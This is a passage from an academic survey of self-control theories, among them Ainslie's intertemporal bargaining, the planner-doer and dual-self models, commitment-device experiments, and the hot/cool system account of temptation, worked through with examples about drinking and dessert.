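A personal rule defines which choices count as tests. If Ruth's rule is "I only drink on Saturdays", a glass on Tuesday would be a lapse. Without the rule, she could call Tuesday's glass a one-off, and Thursday's as well. Good rules use what Ainslie calls bright lines, boundaries that are hard to argue about. "No drink before nine" is brighter than "not too much" because she can check a clock to see whether she has kept it.

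Some exceptions to a rule are safe. A dieter who eats freely at Thanksgiving has little reason to expect that she will eat freely the next day, because Thanksgiving comes once a year. An exception is risky when the excuse for it would fit too many days. Hard weeks are common, so if Ruth accepts one as a reason to drink on a Tuesday, she can no longer expect to refuse on most Tuesdays.

Rules can also make lapses worse. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction*, applies the theory to the abstinence violation effect, the sudden collapse that may follow a single drink or broken diet. The first lapse lowers the person's expectation of holding out, so she has less to protect next time. She may lapse again, which lowers the expectation further. An addict who has tried and spoiled every resolution she can think of is, in Ainslie's word, bankrupt. She still responds to incentives,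 but she can't make herself a promise she would believe. He thinks Alcoholics Anonymous tells members to stay sober one day at a time because a promise that small may still be credible.

People who rely heavily on rules pay for them even when the rules hold. Ainslie names four costs:

- A choice matters more as a precedent than for itself, so the person can't enjoy it for what it is and becomes rigid.
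- A lapse in one place weakens her self-control in similar places.
- She has a motive not to notice her own lapses.
- Criteria that are easy to check replace subtler ones.

A dieter may end up counting calories exactly while losing sight of whether she is healthy. Ainslie links extreme cases of these effects to obsessive-compulsive personality disorder, anorexia and miserliness. He concludes that controlling oneself with rules isn't necessarily rational, if being rational means getting the most reward over a lifetime. Someone who can keep wine out of the house may do better than someone who has to talk herself out of drinking every evening.

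### Does bundling work in the laboratory?

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) gave students a choice between a smaller sum at once and a larger sum a week later, repeated weekly for five weeks. Some students chose afresh each week, and others made one choice that settled all five. According to Ainslie's 2003 paper, the students who chose once took the larger sums substantially more often, and the effect was greater when the reward was pizza. The experimenters also told some of the students who chose weekly that their current choice might indicate their later ones. These students were more patient than the others who chose weekly, but less patient than those who chose once.

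Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found a similar effect in rats, which chose the larger, later reward more often when a single choice fixed the outcome of three trials. The students may have discounted the small sums more steeply than the large ones, in which case bundling can favour patience even when both rates are steady. This would not explain the rats' choices, because non-human animals do not show this difference between small and large rewards. A wish for the experimenter's approval would not explain the rats' choices either.

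Both experiments test whether summing delayed rewards favours patience, and it seems to. Most of their conditions do not test willpower, because subjects in the bundled groups couldn't go back on their first choice. Only the students who heard the suggestion had to hold themselves to a pattern, and an experimenter's suggestion is also a hint about what the experimenter wants.

Ainslie has become more cautious about the size of the effect. In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), he describes as undramatic both Kirby and Guastello's results and those of a 2010 comparison of smokers and non-smokers that he worked on. He attributes this to short series and small rewards. That is plausible, since bundling in the example above wins by only one point with four choices and would win by more with ten. But if bundling explains how people resist ruinous temptations, some experiment should eventually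 find a large effect.

Seeing a choice as part of a series may even make people less patient. Someone who knows she will choose breakfast again tomorrow can have the pastry today and plan to eat fruit for the rest of the week. This is the 77-point plan again, and under Ainslie's theory it will tempt anyone who doesn't regard today's choice as a test. So an experimenter who merely reminds people of future choices could make them either more or less patient, and the theory doesn't predict which.

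In 2021, Ainslie knew of only one experiment that had tried to observe self-prediction directly, and it gave his theory little support. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Two days before each, the subjects reported how much they intended to do and how much they thought they would do. Before the first task, they also said how far they expected to revise these figures for the second. Their answers showed little awareness that one performance was evidence about the next. Ainslie replies that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their stated intentions as resolutions. His reply is fair, but the central step of his theory still lacks a direct demonstration.

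The indirect evidence is more encouraging. In a 1977 experiment, alcoholics who believed they had drunk alcohol craved it afterward, whether or not their drink had contained any, while alcohol they did not know about had no such effect. In a computer game with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Monterosso, Ainslie and colleagues gave players false reports of their partners' moves. A reported defection reduced cooperation more than a reported cooperative move restored it, and the effect lasted longer. Victorian psychologists had observed the same asymmetry in the will, where one lapse could undo many successes. But the game involved two people, so it is only an analogy for one person's successive choices.

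### Resolve, suppression and habit

In his earlier work, Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only the bargain just described. In his 2021 article, he calls this resolve and distinguishes it from suppression, which most experimental psychologists had been studying as willpower. He compares the two to the tactics of a politician whose measure would lose a vote. She can attach it to a larger and more popular bill, or she can refuse to let her opponents speak while she has the floor. Ruth uses resolve when she treats tonight's glass as a test of her whole Saturday rule, and suppression when she looks away from the bottle and talks about something else.

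Even pigeons use suppression. In Ainslie's 1974 experiment, birds holding off from the key would peck the wall beside it or turn around. The method works for seconds or minutes. Over an evening Ruth will think about the wine again, and each time she has to decide whether looking away is still worth the effort. Ainslie thinks suppression feels effortful because we get pleasure from what we do with our attention, and we give up that pleasure when we keep watch on ourselves. He rejects the well-known theory that willpower is a fuel that runs out. Merely expecting a hard task reduced people's self-control as much as doing one, and corrected replications have found that the original effect is small or absent, though some researchers still defend it.

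Resolve needn't feel like effort if the person is sure of it. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath report no urge to smoke that day, and flight attendants who smoke report none during flights, although both groups have strong urges at other times. The strain comes when an exception is arguable, because the person then has to argue both sides and risks finding out later that she fooled herself. In his 2003 paper, Ainslie used the same idea to explain sudden cravings. Diners who have half-decided against dessert crave it when they see the dessert trolley. Seeing it makes them think that they may give in, which arouses their appetite, which makes giving in more likely.

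Some psychologists have proposed habit as a better method than willpower. Ainslie replies that "habit" covers different things. Dressing in a certain order is a routine, which a person can break any morning without consequence. Running every day at eight is what he calls a good habit, and a single lapse without an excuse makes the next day's run less likely. As evidence that the runner is still overcoming something, he notes that she feels a rush of pleasure when a storm prevents her from going. On his view, a good habit is a bargain between successive selves that none of them is currently contesting.

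In *Resolve is always effortful*, one of the commentaries published with the article, Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept the distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that all resolve takes effort. They say the supposedly effortless cases are habits left behind by earlier resolve. Much of this disagreement is about words, since Ainslie also thinks that past resolve produces the effortless cases. But whether the old bargain still has any effect is a factual question, and Ainslie's test of the unexcused lapse could answer it. If one cigarette on the Sabbath brought the cravings back on later Sabbaths, the smoker's calm had depended on the bargain all along.

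Other critics doubt that resolve deserves the central place. Fritz Strack, Roland Deutsch and Bleen Abraham would explain temptation through the general interaction of an impulsive and a reflective system, with no special mechanism for self-control. They add that telling oneself "no" can backfire by bringing the forbidden thing to mind. Bermúdez, in *Willpower needs tactical skill*, points out that the theory does not explain how a person picks the right method for the situation. *Willpower is overrated*, another commentary, reports that studies of daily life disagree about how well resistance works, and that in some it succeeded less than half the time.

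Elpida Tzafestas, a philosopher of science, makes a more basic criticism. She sees no difference in mechanism between persisting in a good course and persisting in a bad one, such as addiction. She prefers to think of urges, drives and learned ambitions as a network without a top level, from which resolve or obsession may emerge. Ainslie could accept much of this. His long-range interests are "higher" only in that they concern a more distant future, and his account of compulsive rules already allows them to do harm.

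### Does tonight's choice cause tomorrow's?

Michael Bratman's objection, which Scott-Kakures takes up, questions whether one choice gives a reason for the next. Suppose Ruth refuses the wine tonight because doing so makes her more likely to refuse it tomorrow. Tomorrow, remembering that she refused may help her predict what she is about to do, but it doesn't seem to give her a reason to do it. And if her choices merely reveal what sort of person she is, then refusing tonight would give her evidence that she is a refuser without making her one.

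Ainslie's answer to a related complaint suggests how he would respond. Bratman and others have said that successive selves aren't really in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody can retaliate against her own past. Ainslie agrees that no one would want to. But if Ruth drinks tonight, then tomorrow she will have less confidence in all the evenings after that, so she will have less to protect by refusing and will be readier to drink, which has the same effect as retaliation. On this account, tonight's choice causes tomorrow's by changing what she believes about her future. The experiment with alcoholics is relevant because it changed what people believed they had drunk without changing their characters, and their cravings changed too. However, those subjects had not broken a resolution, and the experiment measured craving, while the theory is about later choices.

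The reply works only if Ruth will treat tonight's choice as evidence tomorrow. If she will, refusing tonight may be worthwhile, but otherwise it achieves nothing and she would be right to drink. Heeding past choices and ignoring them are both self-sustaining patterns once established, and the theory doesn't explain how a person could reason her way from one to the other.

A further difficulty arises if the person knows when the series will end. On the last of exactly four occasions, the person in the example has no later rewards to protect, so she takes the 50. She can foresee this on the third occasion, so she has no reason to wait then either, and the same reasoning applies to the second and the first. Ainslie's audience game avoided this problem because nobody knew when it would stop, and few people know which drink will be their last. Still, the theory makes self-control depend on a person's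 confidence in her later choices, which the rewards alone do not determine. It can describe why one alcoholic stays sober for twenty years and another relapses after one glass, but it would have trouble predicting which would do which.

### The drinker who knows better

Scott-Kakures also objects that a change of preference over time is not akrasia in the strict sense. Someone who thinks "what the heck" as she reaches for the bottle has changed her mind.

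Bundling partly answers this. At eight in the evening, Ruth can prefer this glass to a clear head tomorrow and, at the same time, prefer a life of clear heads to a life of evenings like this. So she can sincerely regret her drinking while she drinks. Bundling may also fit Sam, who keeps drinking while admitting that it would be best to abstain. If he has broken so many resolutions that he no longer believes in any, he is in the right-hand column of the second table. Abstaining every night would be worth 67 to him, but he doesn't think he can do that, so he sees a choice between 66 for drinking tonight and 56 for not drinking.

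But this Sam, by his own reckoning, does better to drink tonight, whereas Bratman's Sam thinks he does better not to. Ainslie also argues that a person who believes another act would be better is really stating a personal rule, and that she puts it as a belief about value because beliefs seem more solid than rules. In akrasia, too little is staked on the rule to stop her. Scott-Kakures finds this answer remarkable and would like to have read more about it. It makes Sam's judgement one motive among others, and a weak one. Anyone who thinks that Sam has weighed the wine against the morning and correctly found it worse will feel that the theory has replaced what it was meant to explain. The theory explains weakness of will in Holton's sense, the breaking of a resolution, better.

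It also explains Davidson's tired man, who gets up to brush his teeth against his better judgement. Skipping one night would do him no harm. But if his rule is to brush every night, skipping one without an excuse would set a precedent, so he gets up to protect the rule.

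## What does it add to model a person as a planner and a doer?

Ainslie's successive selves take turns, so when Ruth pours the wine at eight, the self who disapproved at breakfast has gone. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Thaler and Shefrin, 1981) adds a self who persists, a far-sighted planner who shares a body with short-sighted doers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the model among Richard Thaler's contributions when he won the Nobel prize in economics.

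Thaler illustrates this with a dinner party in an article from Chicago Booth, his business school. His guests were happy when he took away the cashews they had been eating before the meal. They could have stopped eating on their own, and in standard economics nobody gains by losing an option.

### A planner and a row of doers

In Shefrin and Thaler's (1978) draft of the article, each period of life has its own doer, which decides how much to spend in that period and cares only about the pleasure of that spending. The planner does no spending and cares about the pleasure of all the doers. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against the person's entire future income and leave the later doers with nothing.

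The planner can restrain a doer with a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, that limits what the doer can do. It can also change what the doer wants, for instance through guilt. Guilt makes the doer stop spending sooner, but only by making all spending less enjoyable. The planner therefore adds guilt until any more would hurt today's doer more than it would help later ones.

The planner also explains why a person would side with their earlier preference. Shefrin and Thaler imagine a man who wants fish when he shops at three in the afternoon but knows that by dinner he will want meat. The change of preference alone doesn't settle which he should buy. By contrast, a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen regards his later preference as a mistake, so he has good reason to phone in his order at three. The planner represents that judgement, which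 persists when the food arrives.

However, the planner and the doers disagree only about how to weigh the present against the future. Davidson's tired toothbrusher is not giving in to an immediate pleasure, so the model doesn't obviously explain his behavior.

Shefrin and Thaler support the model with an analogy to firms. A bank owner might interview loan applicants herself but make an employee rely on a credit score, because the employee doesn't keep the profits and may be careless. People seem to impose similar rules on themselves. Christmas clubs, savings schemes that locked money away until December, were popular for years although they paid no interest. Members joined expecting to save more than they otherwise would, so the clubs did more than spare them the trouble of deciding.

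The model also predicts that a compulsory pension raises total saving, because people won't cut their other saving by as much as the pension adds. The evidence available in 1978 supported this only weakly. One survey found that people with pensions also saved more in other ways, but a reanalysis of the same data found no significant effect in either direction. A link between pensions and higher saving could also arise because keen savers choose jobs with pensions.

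### The dual-self game

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turned this picture into a game between a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period. Both kinds of self value today's outcomes identically, but a short-run self ignores the future. Every period has two moves:

1. The long-run self chooses how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants and lowers the utility of both.
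2. The short-run self takes whichever action it now likes best.

The long-run self can't settle the matter once and for all, because it faces the same choice again in the next period.

Suppose Ruth has a cake in her kitchen. Eating it gives her 10 units of utility now and takes away 12 tomorrow. If the long-run self does nothing, the short-run self compares 10 with 0 and eats, which leaves the long-run self with 10 − 12 = −2. To prevent this, the long-run self has to reduce the cake's appeal from 10 to 0. If removing each unit of appeal lowers her utility by g, restraint lowers it by 10g.

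| Cost of self-control | Ruth eats | Ruth abstains | What she does | Most she would pay beforehand to have no cake in the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.1 | −2 | −1 | Abstains | 1 |
| g = 0.3 | −2 | −3 | Eats | 2 |

Her payoff would be 0 without a cake in the house, so she would pay to keep it out in both cases. When g is 0.1, she would pay even though she would have resisted the cake, because resisting is unpleasant. Keeping the cake out is also easy at the shop, where there is nothing to eat on the spot and so the short-run self doesn't care what she buys.

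The short-run self does no real work in this calculation. It always takes the most appealing option, so the long-run self can predict exactly what each level of self-control will achieve. Half measures are pointless, since reducing the cake's appeal to 5 costs effort and she still eats it. The long-run self is in effect choosing between eating and abstaining, and abstaining has a price. Fudenberg and Levine prove that this holds in general. The equilibria of their game match the solutions of a problem with a single chooser, who maximises

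long-run value − g × (the most immediate pleasure available − the immediate pleasure of what she chooses)

The second term is the self-control cost, which is zero when she takes the most tempting option and grows with the pleasure she gives up. This version makes the cost proportional to that pleasure, but the proof also covers other cost functions.

When Ruth eats the cake, she is in one sense doing what is best, because restraint would take so much effort that eating is the better choice. She is akratic only if her better judgement ignores that effort and just weighs the cake against a clear conscience. Fudenberg and Levine, like Thaler and Shefrin, want to show that self-control problems are compatible with rational choice, and they succeed. But if Sam could have put the bottle down with bearable effort and simply didn't, the model does not describe him.

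The model can explain why people are so cautious about small bets. Many would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105. Matthew Rabin showed that if they refuse it at every level of wealth up to $350,000, then at $340,000 they should also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670, which is absurd. Fudenberg and Levine suggest that people decide at the bank how much cash to carry and then spend small winnings on the spot, so they judge a small bet against the cash in their pocket and a large one against their wealth. With a standard curve for the value of money, someone carrying less than $2,100 would refuse the small bet. But Fudenberg and Levine note that quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the same result, so this result doesn't favour their model over its main rival.

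### One chooser who dislikes temptation

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer reached almost the same formula in 2001 without mentioning selves. They began with a single person's preferences over menus, which are sets of options she will later choose from. For a standard chooser, adding an option can't make a menu worse, since she can ignore it. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's weaker axiom, set-betweenness, if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. So if she prefers fruit alone to cake alone, a menu with both can be worse than fruit alone, but not worse than cake alone.

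With their other axioms, this implies that she values a menu as if she took the highest sum of long-run value and temptation among its options, then subtracted the greatest temptation on the menu. For Ruth, the cake has a long-run value of −2 and a temptation of 10g, and fruit has 0 for both. If g is 0.1, the highest sum is 0, for fruit, and subtracting the cake's temptation of 1 gives −1. If g is 0.3, the highest sum is 1, for cake, and subtracting its temptation of 3 gives −2. The dual-self game gave the same results.

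The match depends on the cost of resisting being proportional to the temptation. Suppose instead that resisting costs 0.03 times the square of the pleasure given up. Resisting the cake still costs 3. Frozen yogurt gives 4 now and costs 4.8 tomorrow, for a long-run value of −0.8. Offered only fruit and yogurt, Ruth takes the fruit, because resisting yogurt costs just 0.48. When the cake is there too, the fruit is worth −3 after the cost of resisting, the cake −2 and the yogurt −1.88, so she takes the yogurt as a compromise. Proportional costs can't produce this switch, because choosing fruit over yogurt would always require the same extra effort, whatever else was offered.

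Steeply rising costs also conflict with Gul and Pesendorfer's independence axiom, which implies that uncertainty about getting a dessert should not change which one Ruth picks. If she has only an even chance of receiving her choice, the expected temptation is 5, and resisting it costs 0.75. That is less than the 1 she would lose on average by choosing the cake, so she now chooses the fruit.

### Remembering a number beside a cake

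Fudenberg and Levine prefer steeply rising costs mainly because of a 1999 experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, in which people memorised a number with either two or seven digits, then walked to another room to report it. On the way, each person chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real desserts were on the table, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, against 41 per cent of those remembering two. When people saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

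On their own, these results don't contradict Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, because a memory task could raise g while the cost of self-control stayed proportional to the temptation. Fudenberg and Levine think this is unnatural. If memorising digits makes self-control harder by using up mental resources, then self-control should use up the same resources, and resisting a large temptation should be disproportionately hard. This is a reasonable guess, but the cake experiment didn't test it. A test would need a third dessert or uncertain desserts.

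In 2000, Andrew Ward and Traci Mann reported an effect similar to the one in the cake experiment among people who were trying to limit what they ate, using a different combination of mental tasks. This is encouraging, though a direct repetition with many more people would be stronger evidence. The research on depleted willpower, which Fudenberg and Levine also cite in support of rising costs of self-control, has held up less well. The cake result can also be explained without a second self, since someone busy remembering seven digits may pay less attention to tomorrow and choose whatever looks best.

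### What the 2012 version repaired

In the 2006 model, a short-run self lives for exactly one period, but the model doesn't specify how long a period is. A commitment made in the same period as the temptation is useless, while one made a period earlier can be very valuable, even if periods last only a minute. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) solves this problem by letting the short-run self care somewhat about the future, though less than the long-run self does, so that temptation fades smoothly the further away it is in time.

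This fits data that the 2006 model could not. Myerson and Green (1995) asked people how much hypothetical money they would accept now in place of $1,000 later. Their answers implied a yearly interest rate of 132 per cent over the first week, about 41 per cent between one and six months, and under 7 per cent beyond ten years. The 2006 model and quasi-hyperbolic discounting both predict that the rate drops suddenly once and then stays constant.

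The earlier model had another timing problem. The effort of self-control rose steeply with the amount of temptation and was counted afresh each period, so resisting two cakes at once would take much more effort than resisting them a second apart. The 2012 version adds a stock of mental resources that self-control uses up and time restores, so resisting one cake makes the next harder to resist. In this version, a person can also hold out against a persistent temptation for a while and then give in. The stock solves the timing problem, but Fudenberg and Levine again cite the depletion research as evidence for it.

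They also compare a temptation that comes once with one that stays until the person gives in, such as a bottle of wine in the house. In the cake example with g at 0.1, Ruth loses 1 by resisting once and 2 by eating, so she resists. If the cake stays in the fridge until she eats it, she has to resist it every day. She would lose 3 over three days of restraint, so she does better to eat it today.

The model also gives a rival explanation of bundling. Future temptations have less pull on the short-run self, so refusing a whole series in advance takes less self-control than refusing each one as it comes. This explains why Kirby and Guastello's students were more patient when their choices were bundled, without assuming that they treated today's choice as a precedent. It can't explain why a mere suggestion also made students more patient, an effect that Fudenberg and Levine suspect came from the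 wording of the instructions.

### Could a person's choices reveal a second self?

A unified maximiser, as defined earlier, would not pay for a lock on the drinks cupboard. Gul and Pesendorfer's chooser would, even though she has one complete, consistent and stable ranking, because she ranks "fruit, with cake on the table" below "fruit, with no cake in the house". If outcomes include the temptations a person had to resist, buying a lock is no longer evidence of a coalition. Fudenberg and Levine accept this, and say their model can equally well describe a single self whose behaviour comes from two interacting subsystems.

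No pattern of choices can distinguish Fudenberg and Levine's two selves from one chooser with the matching self-control cost, because their proof shows that the two models are equivalent. Choices could distinguish them only if the short-run self were more capable than the one in their model. If it could look ahead, or knew something that the long-run self didn't, the long-run self might have to bargain with it. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo proposed a model of this kind in which only the short-run self knows its own preferences, and the long-run self offers it deals that pair extra work with extra consumption. We would then expect people to spend more when they work harder, but Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that steeply rising self-control costs would have the same result.

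A better sign of bargaining would be behaviour that changes with what a person expects of herself while her rewards stay the same. When successive selves play against one another, more than one pattern of behaviour can sustain itself. A procrastinator might be ready to act on odd days and reluctant on even ones because each self expects this of the others. The dual-self model usually predicts only one pattern. If one lapse regularly turned long-term abstainers into heavy drinkers, with no change in the cost of resisting, that would favour Ainslie's bargain over a temptation cost. But the cost is hard to measure separately, since a lapse might raise it.

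Choices can also show whether the conflict is between a person's selves at different times or within her at a single moment. A hyperbolic discounter who is sure she will refuse the cake has no reason to pay to keep it away, but someone who bears a self-control cost does, as in the first row of the table.

### Who pays to tie their own hands?

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let students choose their own deadlines for three papers, with a penalty for each day late. The safest plan was to put all three deadlines at the end of the course, since students could still hand work in early. Most chose earlier deadlines anyway. Their class got somewhat lower grades than one whose teacher had spaced the deadlines evenly, so people who want to restrain themselves may not do it well.

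Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested the idea with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount that the client had set. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so its only attraction was the lock, and 202 clients (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, the average balance of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than the control group's, though the gain in money was small, about $8.

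Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present than the future were more likely to open the account. The pattern for men was similar but not statistically significant. This suggests that at least some clients wanted the lock because of a self-control problem, although the study can't show whether that problem was a changing preference or a cost of resisting temptation. A marketer from the bank had visited the clients at home or at work, so some may have opened the account partly to please the marketer.

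Other savers chose commitments that hurt them. In *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment with low-income savers, people picked their own savings plan and penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019, later published in the Review of Economic Studies), Carrera, Royer and colleagues questioned whether demand for commitment measures self-control at all. They gave 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never bring in more money, but 64, 49 and 32 per cent chose it, respectively. They also offered $80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and 27 to 34 per cent accepted. They reported that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more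 also took one to exercise less.

It is hard to see why someone would need help both to exercise more and to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues ruled out confusion between the two offers, and they attribute much of the demand to errors in valuing the contracts. People may also feel some pressure to say yes, which the experiment doesn't separate from error. If the demand for contracts to exercise less shows how many people accept for reasons unrelated to self-control, those reasons could account for about half the demand for contracts to exercise more when the target is 8 visits, and nearly all of it when the target is 16.

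Demand for the contracts to exercise more fell when members were told how often they had really been going and that people at the gym tended to overestimate this. Someone who expects to miss the target also expects to lose the $80, so knowing about a weakness can make a contract meant to help with it less appealing.

Carrera and colleagues found a better way to measure whether people want to change their own future behaviour. A gym member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at $8. If she would pay more than $8 for this incentive, she must also want it to make her go more often. On average, members valued each extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. The members who most valued this effect on their behaviour were no more likely than the others to choose a commitment contract.

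## Do a hot and a cool system compete for control of behaviour?

In the dual-self model, the cake in Ruth's kitchen had a fixed pull of 10 units. But a cake has more pull when she is hungry and can smell it than after a large dinner. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) builds a theory of self-control around such changes.

### Hunger, pain and craving

George Loewenstein, an economist, uses the term visceral factors for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, moods, emotions and cravings. A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and it changes how much a person wants other things. Visceral factors can change quickly, unlike tastes, which change slowly through experience. Ruth may like wine for thirty years but crave a glass for less than an hour.

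The effect of a visceral factor, such as sleepiness, depends on its strength. Someone who is slightly sleepy can sensibly decide to leave work early. Someone sleepier may have to put her alarm clock across the room to stop herself sleeping in. At the extreme, people fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Akrasia belongs in the middle of this range, because at the extreme people no longer act intentionally.

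Loewenstein writes the value that a person's behaviour puts on a good as v(x, a, t), where x is the amount, a is the strength of the relevant visceral factor and t is the delay. He distinguishes this from the value she thinks it is in her interest to put on the good. The gap between the two values widens as an immediate visceral factor gets stronger, but there is hardly any gap when the factor lies in the future. So at breakfast Ruth plans by the value she endorses, and at eight she acts on v.

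A further claim leaves out what the person endorses, which makes it easier to test. Suppose she is indifferent between a small meal now and a larger one later, and we make her equally hungrier on both occasions. She should now prefer the small one:

if v(small, a, 0) = v(large, a, t), then v(small, a′, 0) > v(large, a′, t) whenever a′ is greater than a.

He expects hunger to do this for food but not for money, unless the money would buy food at once. The second half of this prediction looks doubtful. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment in which people either fasted for ten hours or ate shortly before the test, then chose between some chocolate bars now and more of them later. Hunger made people less patient about food, and roughly a quarter of the effect carried over to things unrelated to hunger. At least one other fasting experiment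 found that hunger made people more patient about money, so the spillover isn't settled either.

Loewenstein offers his theory as a rival to hyperbolic discounting, which doesn't explain why people are impulsive about food, sex and drugs in particular, or why cookie shops blow the smell of baking into shopping malls. On his account, closeness in time matters only when it arouses an appetite, and a smell or a small taste can arouse one too. He also notes that in the childbirth study no woman changed her mind about anaesthesia before labour began, though a hyperbolic discounter should sometimes switch as labour approaches.

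### Choosing next week's snack while hungry

People who are not in a visceral state tend to underestimate what it will make them do. Loewenstein sees this in recovering addicts who believe they can safely use a little. He thinks Alcoholics Anonymous helps because newcomers' fresh accounts of their misery keep sober members from forgetting what craving is like. He and his colleagues later called this underestimation the intrapersonal empathy gap. In one of their experiments, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they didn't foresee how curious they would become.

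The gap can also run the other way, as when a hungry shopper buys too much. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested both directions in the snack study mentioned earlier. They offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack in a week's time. They made the offer either just after lunch, when most people would be full, or in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, and told each person at which of these times the snack would come. Each combination had 50 people, and the table shows roughly how many chose junk food over fruit in advance.

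| State when choosing a week ahead | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 43% |
| Full | 55% | 26% |

People allowed for how they would feel next week, since those who expected to be hungry chose junk food about 30 percentage points more often. But being hungry when they chose also added about 20 points, though it was irrelevant to a snack a week away. Read and van Leeuwen varied the time of day and did not measure hunger, so tiredness may account for part of the difference.

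When people chose again a week later, about 70 per cent of those who had planned to eat fruit took the unhealthy snack, while about 5 per cent of the others switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen argue that an empathy gap didn't cause this. People who were hungry when they first chose, and who chose for a time when they would be hungry again, already knew how it felt, yet most of the fruit-planners among them still switched. Hunger did make switching more likely, with roughly 80 per cent switching when hungry and 65 per cent when not. So visceral states explain part of the reversal, and the rest looks like a preference for immediate pleasure.

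### Why covering the marshmallow helps

Around 1970 the psychologist Walter Mischel began testing how long preschool children could wait for a treat. The experimenter left the room, and a child got two treats if she waited for the experimenter to return, or one if she rang a bell to end the wait. Children waited about a minute on average when they could see the treats, but three quarters waited the full 15 minutes when the treats were out of sight. Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen had expected that seeing the treats would help children wait by reminding them what they were waiting for.

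Metcalfe and Mischel (1999), in *A Hot/Cool-System Analysis of Delay of Gratification*, explain self-control with a hot "go" system and a cool "know" system. The hot system consists of fragments of feeling, such as the chewiness of a marshmallow, each linked directly to a response such as reaching for it. The fragments aren't linked to one another, so little can happen between cue and response. The cool system is a dense network of knowledge about the marshmallow, including its shape, its colour and when the experimenter might return. Activation can travel round this network without producing action.

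The two systems are connected where both represent the same feature. Seeing the marshmallow activates the feeling of chewiness, which activates the knowledge that marshmallows are chewy, and activation can then spread to other thoughts. It can also spread back, so thinking about how good the marshmallow would taste rouses the appetite again. On this account, self-control means keeping activation among thoughts that aren't linked to the appetite.

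Each trick that helps children wait fits this scheme. Covering the treat weakens the cue. Playing with a toy sends activation elsewhere. Children who were not waiting for anything played with the same toy only for moments, so the waiting children seem to have used it to get through the wait. Picturing the treat in a different way activates knowledge about it without the feeling. The averages below come from different experiments, some of which must have allowed waits of more than 15 minutes.

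| Condition | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Treats in view | about 1 minute |
| Treats in view, after a suggestion to think of something fun | over 12 minutes |
| Life-size colour pictures of the treats | about 9 minutes |
| Real treats, which the child imagined as pictures | almost 18 minutes |
| Thinking how crunchy and salty some other, unavailable snack would be | almost 17 minutes |

As one child explained, you can't eat a picture.

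The result in the last row fits the theory poorly. Thinking about the taste of pretzels is a very hot thought for a four-year-old, yet it helped children who were waiting for marshmallows more than thinking of pretzels as little logs did. Metcalfe and Mischel explain this by saying that a hot distraction works when the child has no way to act on it. That is reasonable, but it suggests that whether the child attends to the treat's appeal matters more than which system she uses. They also admit that they made their "predictions" years after the results.

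They also make a bolder claim about stress. Mild arousal helps both systems, but as stress grows, the hot system becomes more responsive and the cool one begins to fail. This would be useful to an animal in danger, which has no time to reflect. Metcalfe and Jacobs support the claim in *Stress and imagining future selves* with evidence that marathon runners who had just finished a race remembered events less well than runners tested days earlier. They found a similar effect among New York firefighters recalling dangerous fires. They argue that people use the same ability to remember events and to imagine their own future, so stress should also weaken resolve, Ainslie's name for treating today's choice as a test case. That last step is still a prediction, because the studies tested memory and did not test whether people could resist temptation.

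Because the two systems run at the same time, this kind of theory can explain conflict within a single moment, which a theory of successive selves could not. In *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, Sripada asks how anyone can use willpower at the moment of temptation. A tempted drinker would have to want most of all to drink and also want most of all to resist, which seems impossible. His solution is to divide motivation between a deliberative and an emotional system, each with its own strongest desire. Ruth can then pour the wine at eight while judging that she should leave it.

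### Adding the two systems together

Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, turned the picture into a formula, developing a model that Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, in *Animal Spirits*, had first set out in 2004. The person chooses the option x with the highest

U(x) − h × [M(x*) − M(x)]

U(x) is the value of option x on reflection. M(x) is the strength of its emotional pull, which rises with hunger, craving or a vivid cue, and x* is the option with the strongest pull. The second term is again a self-control cost, but its rate, h, is lower when she has more willpower and higher when something else occupies her mind.

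Since M(x*) is the same whatever she picks, she in effect chooses the option with the highest U(x) + h × M(x). Suppose wine has a U of −2 for Ruth, its pull, M, is 3 on a calm evening, and water scores 0 on both. With h at 0.3, wine totals −1.1 and she drinks water. If a craving raises the pull to 10, wine totals 1 and she drinks it. She also drinks wine on a calm evening if distraction raises h to 0.8, because wine then totals 0.4.

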